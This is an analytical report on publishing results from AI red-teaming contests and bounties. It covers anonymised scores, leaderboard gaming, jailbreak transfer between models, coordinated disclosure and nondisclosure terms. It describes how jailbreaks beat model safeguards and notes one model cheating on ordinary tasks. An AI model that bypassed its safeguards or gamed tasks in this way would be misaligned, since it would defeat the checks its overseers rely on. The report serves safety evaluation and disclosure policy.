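The code names conceal less than they seem to. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists the developers whose models were in the contest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The leaderboard names models from all of these except Google DeepMind and Amazon, so both companies must be behind some of the seven code names, and every model they had in the contest must have scored between 2.99 and 4.62 per cent. Readers can't tell which score belongs to which company, but the range is narrow enough that this hardly matters.

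The research team published named results for Google models anyway. After the contest, it tested 19 models, including every contest model that was publicly available, with attacks that entrants had written. One reusable attack worked on 58 per cent of the test scenarios with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked on 33 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, which had the worst score in the whole contest. The comparison reflects poorly on Google, but it covers only one attack and may be unrepresentative. The three Gemini models could plausibly be three of the code-named models, although the researchers do not match them to code names.

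Small details in the leaderboard give further clues to the code-named models' identities. Entrants held 35,885 chats with Model Orion, and at least 79,000 with each of the other six code-named models. Gray Swan paid $300 each week to the first person to make a given model fail in all of that week's scenarios, and Orion has no winner for the first two weeks, so it probably joined late. Someone who knows when a company finished a particular model could use that to help identify Orion. The researchers also warn that o3's late arrival may have inflated its success rate, and the same could be true of Orion.

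Entrants could also try to identify a model more directly, by asking it who made it or by comparing its phrasing and refusals with those of models they already knew. The organisers gave each agent a role, such as a medical clerk or a seller of insulin, which probably made the crudest questions less effective. Gray Swan also warned entrants that attempts to identify or name the anonymised models might lead to disqualification. This rule would have had little point if the organisers had thought identification impossible, and it does not bind people who read the results later.

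Attack records could also reveal a model's identity. The researchers found that models from the same developer tend to fall to the same attacks. With a list of the attacks that worked on Spica, an outsider could try them on public models and look for the closest match, which would point towards Spica's developer. The leaderboard contains only totals, which makes this matching much harder.

### Anonymous grades for public products

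MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, faced the same choice outside a contest. For its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, it graded 39 publicly available systems from leading vendors on a five-grade scale from Poor to Excellent, once on ordinary safety and once under jailbreak attacks. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade, 29 of them by one grade and six by two, and none did better.

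MLCommons calls the systems De-Identified System 1, De-Identified System 2 and so on. It says it de-identified the results "for the v0.5 release" and gives no reason. A version number below 1 usually marks a draft, so MLCommons most likely withheld the names because its method was still changing and a wrong grade published under a company's name is hard to retract.

Even without names, the results show that attacks lowered the grade of nearly every system. Leaving out the names hurts buyers most. Five systems fell from Good to Poor, and a customer who chose one of them for its safety grade cannot find out from these results.

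### Evaluators that name everyone

By 2026, some companies were willing to be named in public tests, although the DEF CON story might suggest otherwise. According to NIST, several frontier AI labs helped to analyse the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, although the paper named every model and entrants had broken all of them. Reflection AI named Beam as a target before it knew the result.

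Some evaluators may not need companies to take part. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a public ranking of four named models in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software that recombined them into a vast range of new attacks. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Each model's score is the amount an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

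Finding an attack that worked across every field cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. They caution that the ranking covers only the attacks they ran and that a good score does not prove that a model is secure. The lawyers of 2023 presumably had this kind of table in mind, since it names two companies' products as easy to use for mass harm.

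Gray Swan's tracker covers far more models, with 78 named reports by early December 2026. Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. On its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, single attack attempts succeed 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks.

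Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes for Gray Swan's October contest. Weak results for Google DeepMind's models still appeared on the tracker a few weeks later. It won't be clear until the next few contests whether any sponsor will object and withdraw.

FAR.AI and Gray Swan don't say, in the announcement and on the tracker's front page respectively, whether the companies consented or gave any special access. FAR.AI probably used ordinary accounts, because it wanted to measure what an attacker would pay, which makes most sense for models an attacker can reach. Gray Swan could test released models the same way, but it also works for several of the companies before release and may have had their help.

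In follow-up tests to the 2025 contest, the researchers used OpenAI's public interface for OpenAI's models and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, for the rest. Testing one model's attacks on another cost about $1,000. At that price, a company that refuses to be named in a comparison can't do much to prevent one.

Contests are harder to run without the companies' help. AI Village needed access keys with high usage limits that would keep working while thousands of people asked for forbidden things. Ordinary accounts could have been banned. A contest that includes unreleased models can get access to them only from the companies.

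| Evaluation | Access | Names next to results |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON challenge, 2023 | Keys protected from bans, high usage limits, some research models | None of 8 |
| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | Included several unreleased models | 15 of 22 |
| Follow-up tests to that contest, 2025 | Ordinary commercial access | Yes |
| MLCommons v0.5 | Publicly available systems | None of 39 |
| FAR.AI leaderboard, July 2026 | No statement, probably ordinary accounts | All 4 |
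| Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | No statement, covers released models | Yes, in 78 reports |

Bargaining power could explain most of the cases in the table. A company can ask for anonymity when the evaluator needs something only the company can provide, but it has no such leverage when the evaluator can buy access like any other customer. MLCommons is an exception, because it withheld the names even though the systems it tested were publicly available. It must have had another reason, perhaps related to its unfinished method or its relations with the companies.

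A more recent arrangement doesn't fit either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access like its own employees have. This is much deeper access than any contest has had, and METR will still publish the results of its risk assessments with Anthropic identified. Unlike a contest, though, METR's assessment does not rank Anthropic against its rivals. Anthropic has also done well in several existing rankings, with the three lowest attack success rates in the 2025 contest and a model that held out against FAR.AI. It therefore has little to lose by being open, and its example is weak evidence about what a company with worse scores would accept.

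Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period to fix findings before publication, much like the delay agreed for DEF CON. These reasons support withholding attack texts and technical details, or publishing them late, but not permanently leaving a company's name off its score. The case for permanent anonymity still rests on motives that outsiders have had to infer.

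## Does hiding scores prevent gaming?

Organisers of machine-learning contests have dealt with gaming for more than a decade, so the evidence about it is much better than the evidence about companies' fear of embarrassment. Their usual defence is a hidden test set, since entrants can't copy answers they never see. But most organisers return a score for each submission, and every score reveals a little about the answers.

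### How scores give away the answers

Suppose an organiser sets 2,000 yes/no questions and returns a score for every submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Submit 2,000 random answers. About 1,000 will be right, give or take 18 or so.
2. If fewer than half are right, flip every answer. A set with 980 right answers becomes one with 1,020.
3. Repeat until there are 200 sets of answers, nearly all slightly better than guessing.
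4. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 200 sets.

Let n be the number of questions and k the number of scored submissions. A random set of answers lands, on average, √(n/2π) right answers away from half. After the flipping, each set therefore has a probability of 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) of being right on any one question, which is only 50.9 per cent here. The vote does much better than any single set because the errors are nearly independent and mostly cancel out. On each question, the expected number of right votes is √(2k/πn) standard deviations above half. The normal curve converts that lead into the share of questions that the majority gets right, as long as k is well below n:

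share right ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

With k = 200 and n = 2,000, this is 0.5 + 0.318 × 0.316, or about 60 per cent. The entrant gets roughly 1,200 answers right without any skill, and would still get 50 per cent on new questions.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed a slightly weaker attack, in which the entrant discards the below-average sets instead of flipping them. In the example above, that would give about 57 per cent. They proved that the gain still grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). They also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker's leaderboard score kept improving, but the same answers did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

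Rounding the scores doesn't help much. The attack tolerates errors of up to about 1/√n, which is 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 questions, so an organiser who rounded to the nearest whole per cent would still give away useful information. More detailed feedback is far worse. If the organiser marked each yes/no answer right or wrong, a single submission would reveal the whole answer key.

### The Ladder

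Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it is a large enough improvement. The organiser chooses a step size, and the algorithm compares each submission's error rate with the best one the entrant has seen. If the new rate is lower by more than the step, the entrant sees it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again.

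If the step in the example were 3 percentage points, a submission would need about 60 more right answers than the displayed best to change the displayed score. Chance usually moves a random submission by only about 18 right answers, so the attacker would see the same score for nearly all of the 200 submissions and couldn't tell which ones to flip.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee about what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error. At any moment, the best submission so far has some true error rate, meaning the rate it would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Leaderboard error is the largest gap that ever opens up between this true rate and the displayed one. With a suitable step size, the Ladder keeps it, with high probability, to at most the order of

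(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

however cleverly the entrant uses earlier scores. On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with √k. If entrants send in 200,000 submissions instead of 200, √k becomes about 32 times larger, but the Ladder's bound for 2,000 questions rises by only about 15 per cent.

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 2,000 questions and 200 submissions, the expression comes to about 0.19 before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. An error of 19 percentage points is worse than the damage from the attack. This is a worst case, and in Blum and Hardt's simulation the Ladder showed only a small bias. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the algorithm that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, meaning that entries are tuned to particular test items and their scores don't carry over to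 new ones. *Climbing a shaky ladder* later improved the bound to the order of 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness.

Entrants can also get round the Ladder by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items an organiser needs for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

Honest entrants seem to lose little. Blum and Hardt reran a real contest from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, using a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically. The rerun covered 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The only change in the final top ten was that the sixth- and eighth-place teams swapped positions.

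### Four measures and what each one protects

"Hiding the scores to prevent gaming" can refer to several different policies:

| Measure | What it prevents | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding test items | Copying answers or training a system on the questions | When the organiser retires the test set |
| Hiding scores during the event | Working out answers from feedback | When submissions close, unless the organiser reuses the test set |
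| Limiting submissions | Collecting enough feedback to work out many answers | When submissions close, unless the organiser reuses the test set |
| Hiding final scores for good | Using one event's results to prepare for the next | When the organiser retires the test set |

The mathematical case for hiding scores is strongest during the event, because an entrant who gets no feedback can't learn from it. But entrants then can't tell whether their code works, so many organisers compromise. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which reviews how organisers score contests, describes how Kaggle computes live scores on one part of the test set and reveals scores on the other part only at the end. Live standings also affect how hard people try, which is a separate reason for hiding them.

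Limiting submissions reduces an attacker's gain less than proportionally, because the gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Cutting the allowance from 200 to 50 reduces the gain from 10 percentage points to 5, and even five submissions would give more than 1.5.

Preventing gaming is a much weaker reason for hiding final scores, because nobody can use a score to improve an entry after submissions close. If the organiser then retires the test set, publishing the scores can't help anyone game it.

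A reused test set is harder to protect. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* cites the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged that entrants might overfit to those tasks.

Even then, keeping final scores secret permanently does little good. A team can exploit a score only if it knows which answers earned it, and each team normally knows only its own answers. In the example with 2,000 questions, a team can gain about 0.9 percentage points from one score. A team that received one final score a year could gain about 2 points after ten years, far less than it could from 200 scores during a single event. Hiding the table from the public also doesn't prevent this attack if the organiser still emails each team its score, because a team needs only its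 own score to carry it out.

The exception is a contest that also publishes entrants' answers. Anyone could then match each set of answers to its score and combine them all, so an organiser who wants to reuse the test set has to withhold either the answers or the scores.

### How much gaming happened in practice

Most of the evidence comes from contests unrelated to AI safety. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Blum and Hardt had already suggested a possible reason. Entrants who use scores only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

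*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring. It identifies the competitions with the widest average gaps between public and private scores, and concludes that entrants can easily overfit to the public scores. Both findings can be true, since a list of the most extreme cases shows that wide gaps occur, but the larger sample is a better guide to how common they are.

Kaggle's record also comes from contests with protections against gaming. Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit and awarded prizes on private scores, so gaming the public leaderboard didn't directly win anything. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* mentions two remaining motives: discouraging rivals with an unbeatable public score, and recovering the hidden answers to use as extra training data. People who enter red teaming contests are unusually good at finding loopholes, so the risk may be higher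 in safety competitions than Kaggle's record suggests.

A more recent contest tested AI agents on industrial maintenance, with tasks such as looking up a chiller's sensor data or grouping repair jobs. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 11 completed both tracks. In the planning track, entrants rewrote the code and instructions that an agent used to plan its work. In the execution track, they rewrote the code that carried out the plan. Teams could make up to 50 attempts each and got public scores on 11 scenarios. The organisers then tested each team's best public entry in each track on 11 new scenarios. Entrants did not see the questions in either set.

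The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.62 for planning and −0.13 for execution. (A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Patel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.69 for planning across all 20 teams with a planning score. The 0.62 figure probably covers only the 11 teams that completed both tracks. In execution, the team with the highest public score fell from 72.73 to 45.45 on the hidden scenarios, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

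Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores contained no information about hidden performance, but the data are too limited to support that conclusion with confidence. With 13 teams, a correlation of −0.13 has a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be moderately positive. The scores were also very noisy. Each of the 11 scenarios was worth about 9 points, and a system that succeeds 55 per cent of the time will typically score about 15 points above or below its true level.

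Gaming isn't a good explanation for the execution result either. If teams had tuned their agents to the public scenarios, their public scores should have been higher than their hidden ones, but the averages were nearly the same, at 54.6 public and 53.2 hidden. The planning average fell from 54.0 to 42.7. That could be due to tuning, but the hidden scenarios may have been harder. Choosing each team's best public entry would also have favoured entries that scored well by luck.

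The scoring formula gave teams a reason to tune for the public scores, which had a weight of 60 per cent, while hidden scores had only 30. The last 10 per cent went to a measure of semantic matching, which hardly counted because the organisers scored it from 0 to 1 and the other two from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would swap the winner and the runner-up. Outsiders can check this because Patel and colleagues published the final ranking, the scoring data and both sets of scenarios. However, the hidden scenarios can no longer be used as a secret test now that they are public.

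### Secret questions with public results

The Stanford prediction contest kept its test set hidden but returned a score for every submission. Stanford AIMS calculated each score on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 of the AI systems' hidden responses, which makes the majority-vote attack much harder. Flipping works in the yes/no example because all 200 scores are calculated on the same 2,000 answers, but with a fresh draw, a good score may only mean that the draw was easy. If the pool of responses is small, the draws will overlap, and competitors can still gather some information over repeated submissions.

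The rules also ban attempts to recover the hidden answers. Entrants' code could contact AI models from five companies through a controlled connection, but the platform blocked all other outbound traffic, which made it harder to leak test data.

The top ten teams must publish their code under an open licence, so other researchers can run it on new data and see whether it predicts how AI systems perform or only exploits a quirk of the test. The organisers also ask teams to disclose any outside data or AI coding assistants they use. The manual review of top entries began on 1 December, so the lack of a final ranking in the first days of December doesn't suggest that anyone is withholding it.

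In red teaming, the set of attacks needs protection from gaming. A developer who trains a model to refuse 500 known attacks can raise the model's score on them without making it safer against new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the researchers built from successful attacks in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and harmful behaviour, for a total of 4,700.

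The researchers planned a "private leaderboard to prevent overfitting to known attacks and active misuse". They are among the few safety contest organizers who have given a written reason for keeping something private. They also planned to update the benchmark with attacks from later contests, which would make training on any one version less useful to a developer.

"Private" is ambiguous, though, because the researchers also planned to release the test cases publicly. They may have meant to publish a sample and keep a hidden set for scoring. Keeping some attacks secret makes sense as a defence against gaming, but hiding the models' scores from the public does not, since developers could still overfit to any attacks they had seen.

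### Testing in private and publishing the best score

Keeping scores secret can also make gaming easier. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popularity, not safety. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it about 64 per cent of the time. Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the results in private.

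Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also took random samples of contests from January to March 2025 to count the code-named models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The paper's NeurIPS 2025 version adds that one provider tested 27 variants before releasing a single model, which took second place.

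A company that can score many variants privately and publish only the highest score has an advantage even if the variants are all equally good. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less convincing because the paper's summary of the results gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

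In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between 1052 and 1069 is ordinary noise.

The two sides are partly addressing different points about the identical copies. The researchers object that a company can choose the luckier of two noisy scores, and we would expect the margins of error to overlap in that case. LMArena's better answer is that voting continues after release. New votes work like a new test set, so a score that was high only by luck will gradually fall.

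If one of 27 variants really is better at pleasing Arena's voters, it will keep its high rating as fresh votes come in. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because the site has helped a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will tune their models to Arena instead of improving them generally. Who is right depends on how closely voters' preferences match what other users need, which can't be determined by counting private variants.

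Companies may also have learned from the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena's test data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that access to past questions can be valuable.

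Both sides have something at stake. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money by evaluating models for AI labs and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

They also disagree about whether private testing was secret. The researchers call it an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. LMArena says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any provider could use them. But in the same reply, it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants. This suggests that private testing was public knowledge, but the written rules did not yet say that a company could test many versions and choose among them. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains such a sentence, presumably added after the dispute.

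Cohere's summary of the study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), recommends that Arena publish every score, including private variants' scores, and set a public limit on how many variants a company can test at once, such as three. Arena chose milder rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score was "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena was marking the score of any model with pre-release votes as preliminary until the model had enough new votes. It also required companies that launched a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version would be identical. These rules address lucky scores and switched models, but outsiders still can't see how the unreleased variants scored.

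The same thing could happen in AI safety if a developer put ten versions of a model through a closed red teaming arena and announced only the result for the one attackers found hardest to break. Gray Swan's spring 2025 leaderboard protects against this better than Arena does, because even the code-named models' scores stayed on it.

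## Why are successful attacks shared with a few and kept from the public?

The texts of successful attacks are the riskiest records from a red teaming contest to publish, because anyone who reads a working attack can use it. This reason for secrecy is on record, unlike fear of embarrassment. Dziemian and colleagues write that they described the most reusable attacks from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest only in general terms "to prevent misuse".

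### How much harm a published attack could do

The harm depends on how long the attack keeps working and how many other systems it works on.

Some attacks keep working on newer models. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying jailbreaks, tested it with the jailbreaks it already had. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked on the first day. It also lists 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, so newer models resist more of them. But 0DIN had little time with Fable 5 and calls 11 a minimum.

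Attacks also transfer from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 successful attacks on each of the 13 models in the contest. The 44 that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, a much easier target, never worked on Opus. One entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A reader who saw one of them could have adapted it by changing a few words.

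Publishing an attack that works only some of the time is still risky if attackers can retry it. Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model where the attacks had first succeeded, but an attack that works half the time has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

### Report, fix, publish

Software companies have long had the same problem. They usually handle it through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the fix. The six-month delay at DEF CON was modeled on this practice. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach whoever can fix the flaw.

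People who find a flaw often set a deadline for publishing it, so that the maker can't keep it quiet by never fixing it. Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, has given makers 90 days. It will cut this to 30 days for serious flaws it reports from January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

Disclosure deadlines make sense for software because a fix normally ends the danger, at least for people who install it. Flaws in AI models often have no such fix. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says that a machine-learning model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so its flaws are often harder to pin down but can still be easy to exploit.

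Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example of a fix. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

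This was quicker than most software deadlines. Because Anthropic runs the model on its own systems or its partners', it could protect every user without asking them to install anything. But the classifier is a filter around the model, and it makes the product slightly worse for ordinary users. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A company that releases a model for download is in an even weaker position because it can't change the copies people already have.

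An attack with no clean fix may stay dangerous for years, which is a reason never to publish it. But in that case, delaying publication to give the company time for repairs achieves nothing, and users keep relying on the system without knowing about the weakness.

Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, sorts flaws into two categories in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, and one of its criteria for these is that "a specific technical fix exists and is feasible to implement". It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in the other category. The distinction is sensible, but Transluce counts universal jailbreaks (those that work across a wide range of harmful requests) as security vulnerabilities, even though they are among the flaws least likely to have a specific fix.

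Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. On one of its four measures, a technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, so publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe by definition. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon. But a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide gets the lowest rating however many people know about it, so by Anthropic's own reasoning some successful attacks are safe to publish.

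### Who received what from Gray Swan's contest

Gray Swan divided up the data from its late-2025 contest as follows:

| Recipient | What Gray Swan provides |
|---|---|
| Each partner lab | All attack data on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | All the data |
| Anyone who asks | An offer to evaluate a model on the 2,679 selected attacks |
| The public | The test environment without the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Qwen |

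Dziemian and colleagues say they share the data to support research on making models more robust. They don't explain why each lab gets only part of it. The sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks after the spring 2025 contest, so the new arrangement is stricter. The likely reason is that no company wants its rivals to have working attacks on its products.

This restriction hinders defenders. The attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best to other models, so other companies had the most to learn from them. Anthropic gets these attacks, but OpenAI doesn't. The two government institutes have all the attacks and could warn the other companies, but CAISI mentions only plans to improve its own tests and advise on future contests.

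The 95 public attacks all worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model, meaning one that only its maker or licensed partners can run. Gray Swan presumably thought they would give an attacker little help against the leading commercial systems. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers ran each attack only once per model. An attack with a 5 per cent chance of working on each of the nine closed models in the contest would fail on all nine, and so look harmless, about 63 per cent of the time.

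The choice also protects some users better than others. People who run Qwen bear most of the risk from the published attacks, and Alibaba can't update their copies. Gray Swan has not said why it chose an open model. It may have reasoned that attackers can already practise on a downloaded model in private for as long as they like, so 95 more examples would help them little.

### Contests and bounties under nondisclosure agreements

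The misuse argument is strong for Gray Swan's private arenas, where entrants sign nondisclosure agreements, because a model without safeguards might give dangerous help to anyone who asked. Kahn reports that every model in the public arena, by contrast, has its safeguards on.

AI companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Many of these work like contests, with a fixed set of forbidden questions and a prize for the first person to get the AI to answer them all.

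Anthropic published the results of its early competitions. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. The company then ran a public challenge with eight levels in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and that four teams won a total of $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another with a nearly universal one.

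Anthropic's next bounty, in May 2025, was by invitation only. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company says it limited entry so that it could give entrants timely feedback, a reason unrelated to misuse.

Anthropic's current programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Under the terms in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, entrants sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, the models, the other entrants or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may publish whatever entrants submit.

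The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is the hardest part to justify, because the danger should be lowest after a fix. The ban might exist because a variant could still get past the new safeguards, or because the same jailbreak could work on another company's model. Anthropic doesn't give either reason in the terms, and neither would apply to every jailbreak.

OpenAI's terms are at least as strict. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated this wording that autumn, as did OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) the following April. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward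 to $50,000. It did not say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won, and no results from any of these bounties appear to be public.

OpenAI has a public bounty for other safety problems. It accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time, but leaves jailbreaks to its private programmes (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it may prefer to use the public bounty for problems that most resemble ordinary software bugs, since it will consider other flaws case by case if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

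### Does the argument cover scores as well?

The risk of misuse justifies keeping dangerous attack texts from the public. It is a much weaker reason to withhold counts, success rates or rankings, because these don't show anyone how to hijack an agent. Dziemian and colleagues withheld nearly all of their attacks but still published a success rate for every model by name.

Anthropic similarly separates totals from details for the flaws it finds in other people's software. Its public dashboard shows how many flaws it has reported and how many the software's maintainers have acknowledged and patched. The details stay private until the disclosure period ends. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the same kind of totals for their bounties.

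The best argument against publishing the number of successful attacks is that even a count can help an attacker. If OpenAI announced that one person had found a universal jailbreak, others would know it was possible and might look harder. This argument has some force when the questions are about biological weapons, since one success could matter a great deal. But HackerOne announced that kind of success in March 2025, and a company could delay the news until it had dealt with the jailbreak.

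A ranking might also direct attackers to the weakest system, depending on what they want. Someone who wants help making a weapon can use any model, so a ranking saves time. But stealing a particular company's data requires attacking whichever agent that company uses, so knowing that another model is weaker helps less.

Attackers can also work out a rough ranking themselves. In Gray Swan's contest, attempts succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against the weakest model and 0.5 per cent against the strongest. In 100 attempts on each, an attacker of average skill would expect to beat the weakest model eight or nine times and the strongest at most once or twice. Testing all 13 models this way would take 1,300 attempts, and the average entrant made almost 600, so two or three people could do it in a few weeks. A hospital or a small business choosing a model is much less likely to make that effort,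 so withholding the ranking would hurt ordinary buyers more than determined attackers.

It is harder to decide whether to publish detailed breakdowns, because they could help an attacker choose where to start. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, but 8.9 per cent when it used other software tools. An organiser that thought the risk was serious could publish the overall rates immediately and the breakdown after the company had responded.

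### What outsiders can't check

Even when the scores are public, outsiders can't tell whether the judge was right without seeing the attacks. Gray Swan published its instructions for the AI judge, but the researchers chose the pass threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. Someone with all the replies could work out how many of the 8,648 successes would still count under a stricter threshold.

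Outsiders also can't repeat the test. They can try their own attacks in the same scenarios in the public environment, but different attackers might get very different results. Or they can ask Gray Swan to run an evaluation on the selected attacks, but then they have to trust the results it reports.

Outsiders find it especially hard to check whether a company has fixed a reported weakness. OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report in GPT-5.6, mitigates them and tests again, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without the jailbreaks. Anthropic claims that its new classifier stops over 99 per cent of uses of the Amazon technique. This claim has somewhat better support, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found them extremely strong. But the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI found.

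Secrecy also makes disputes hard to settle. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, describes a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Only Anthropic could check its records of what the model had produced.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

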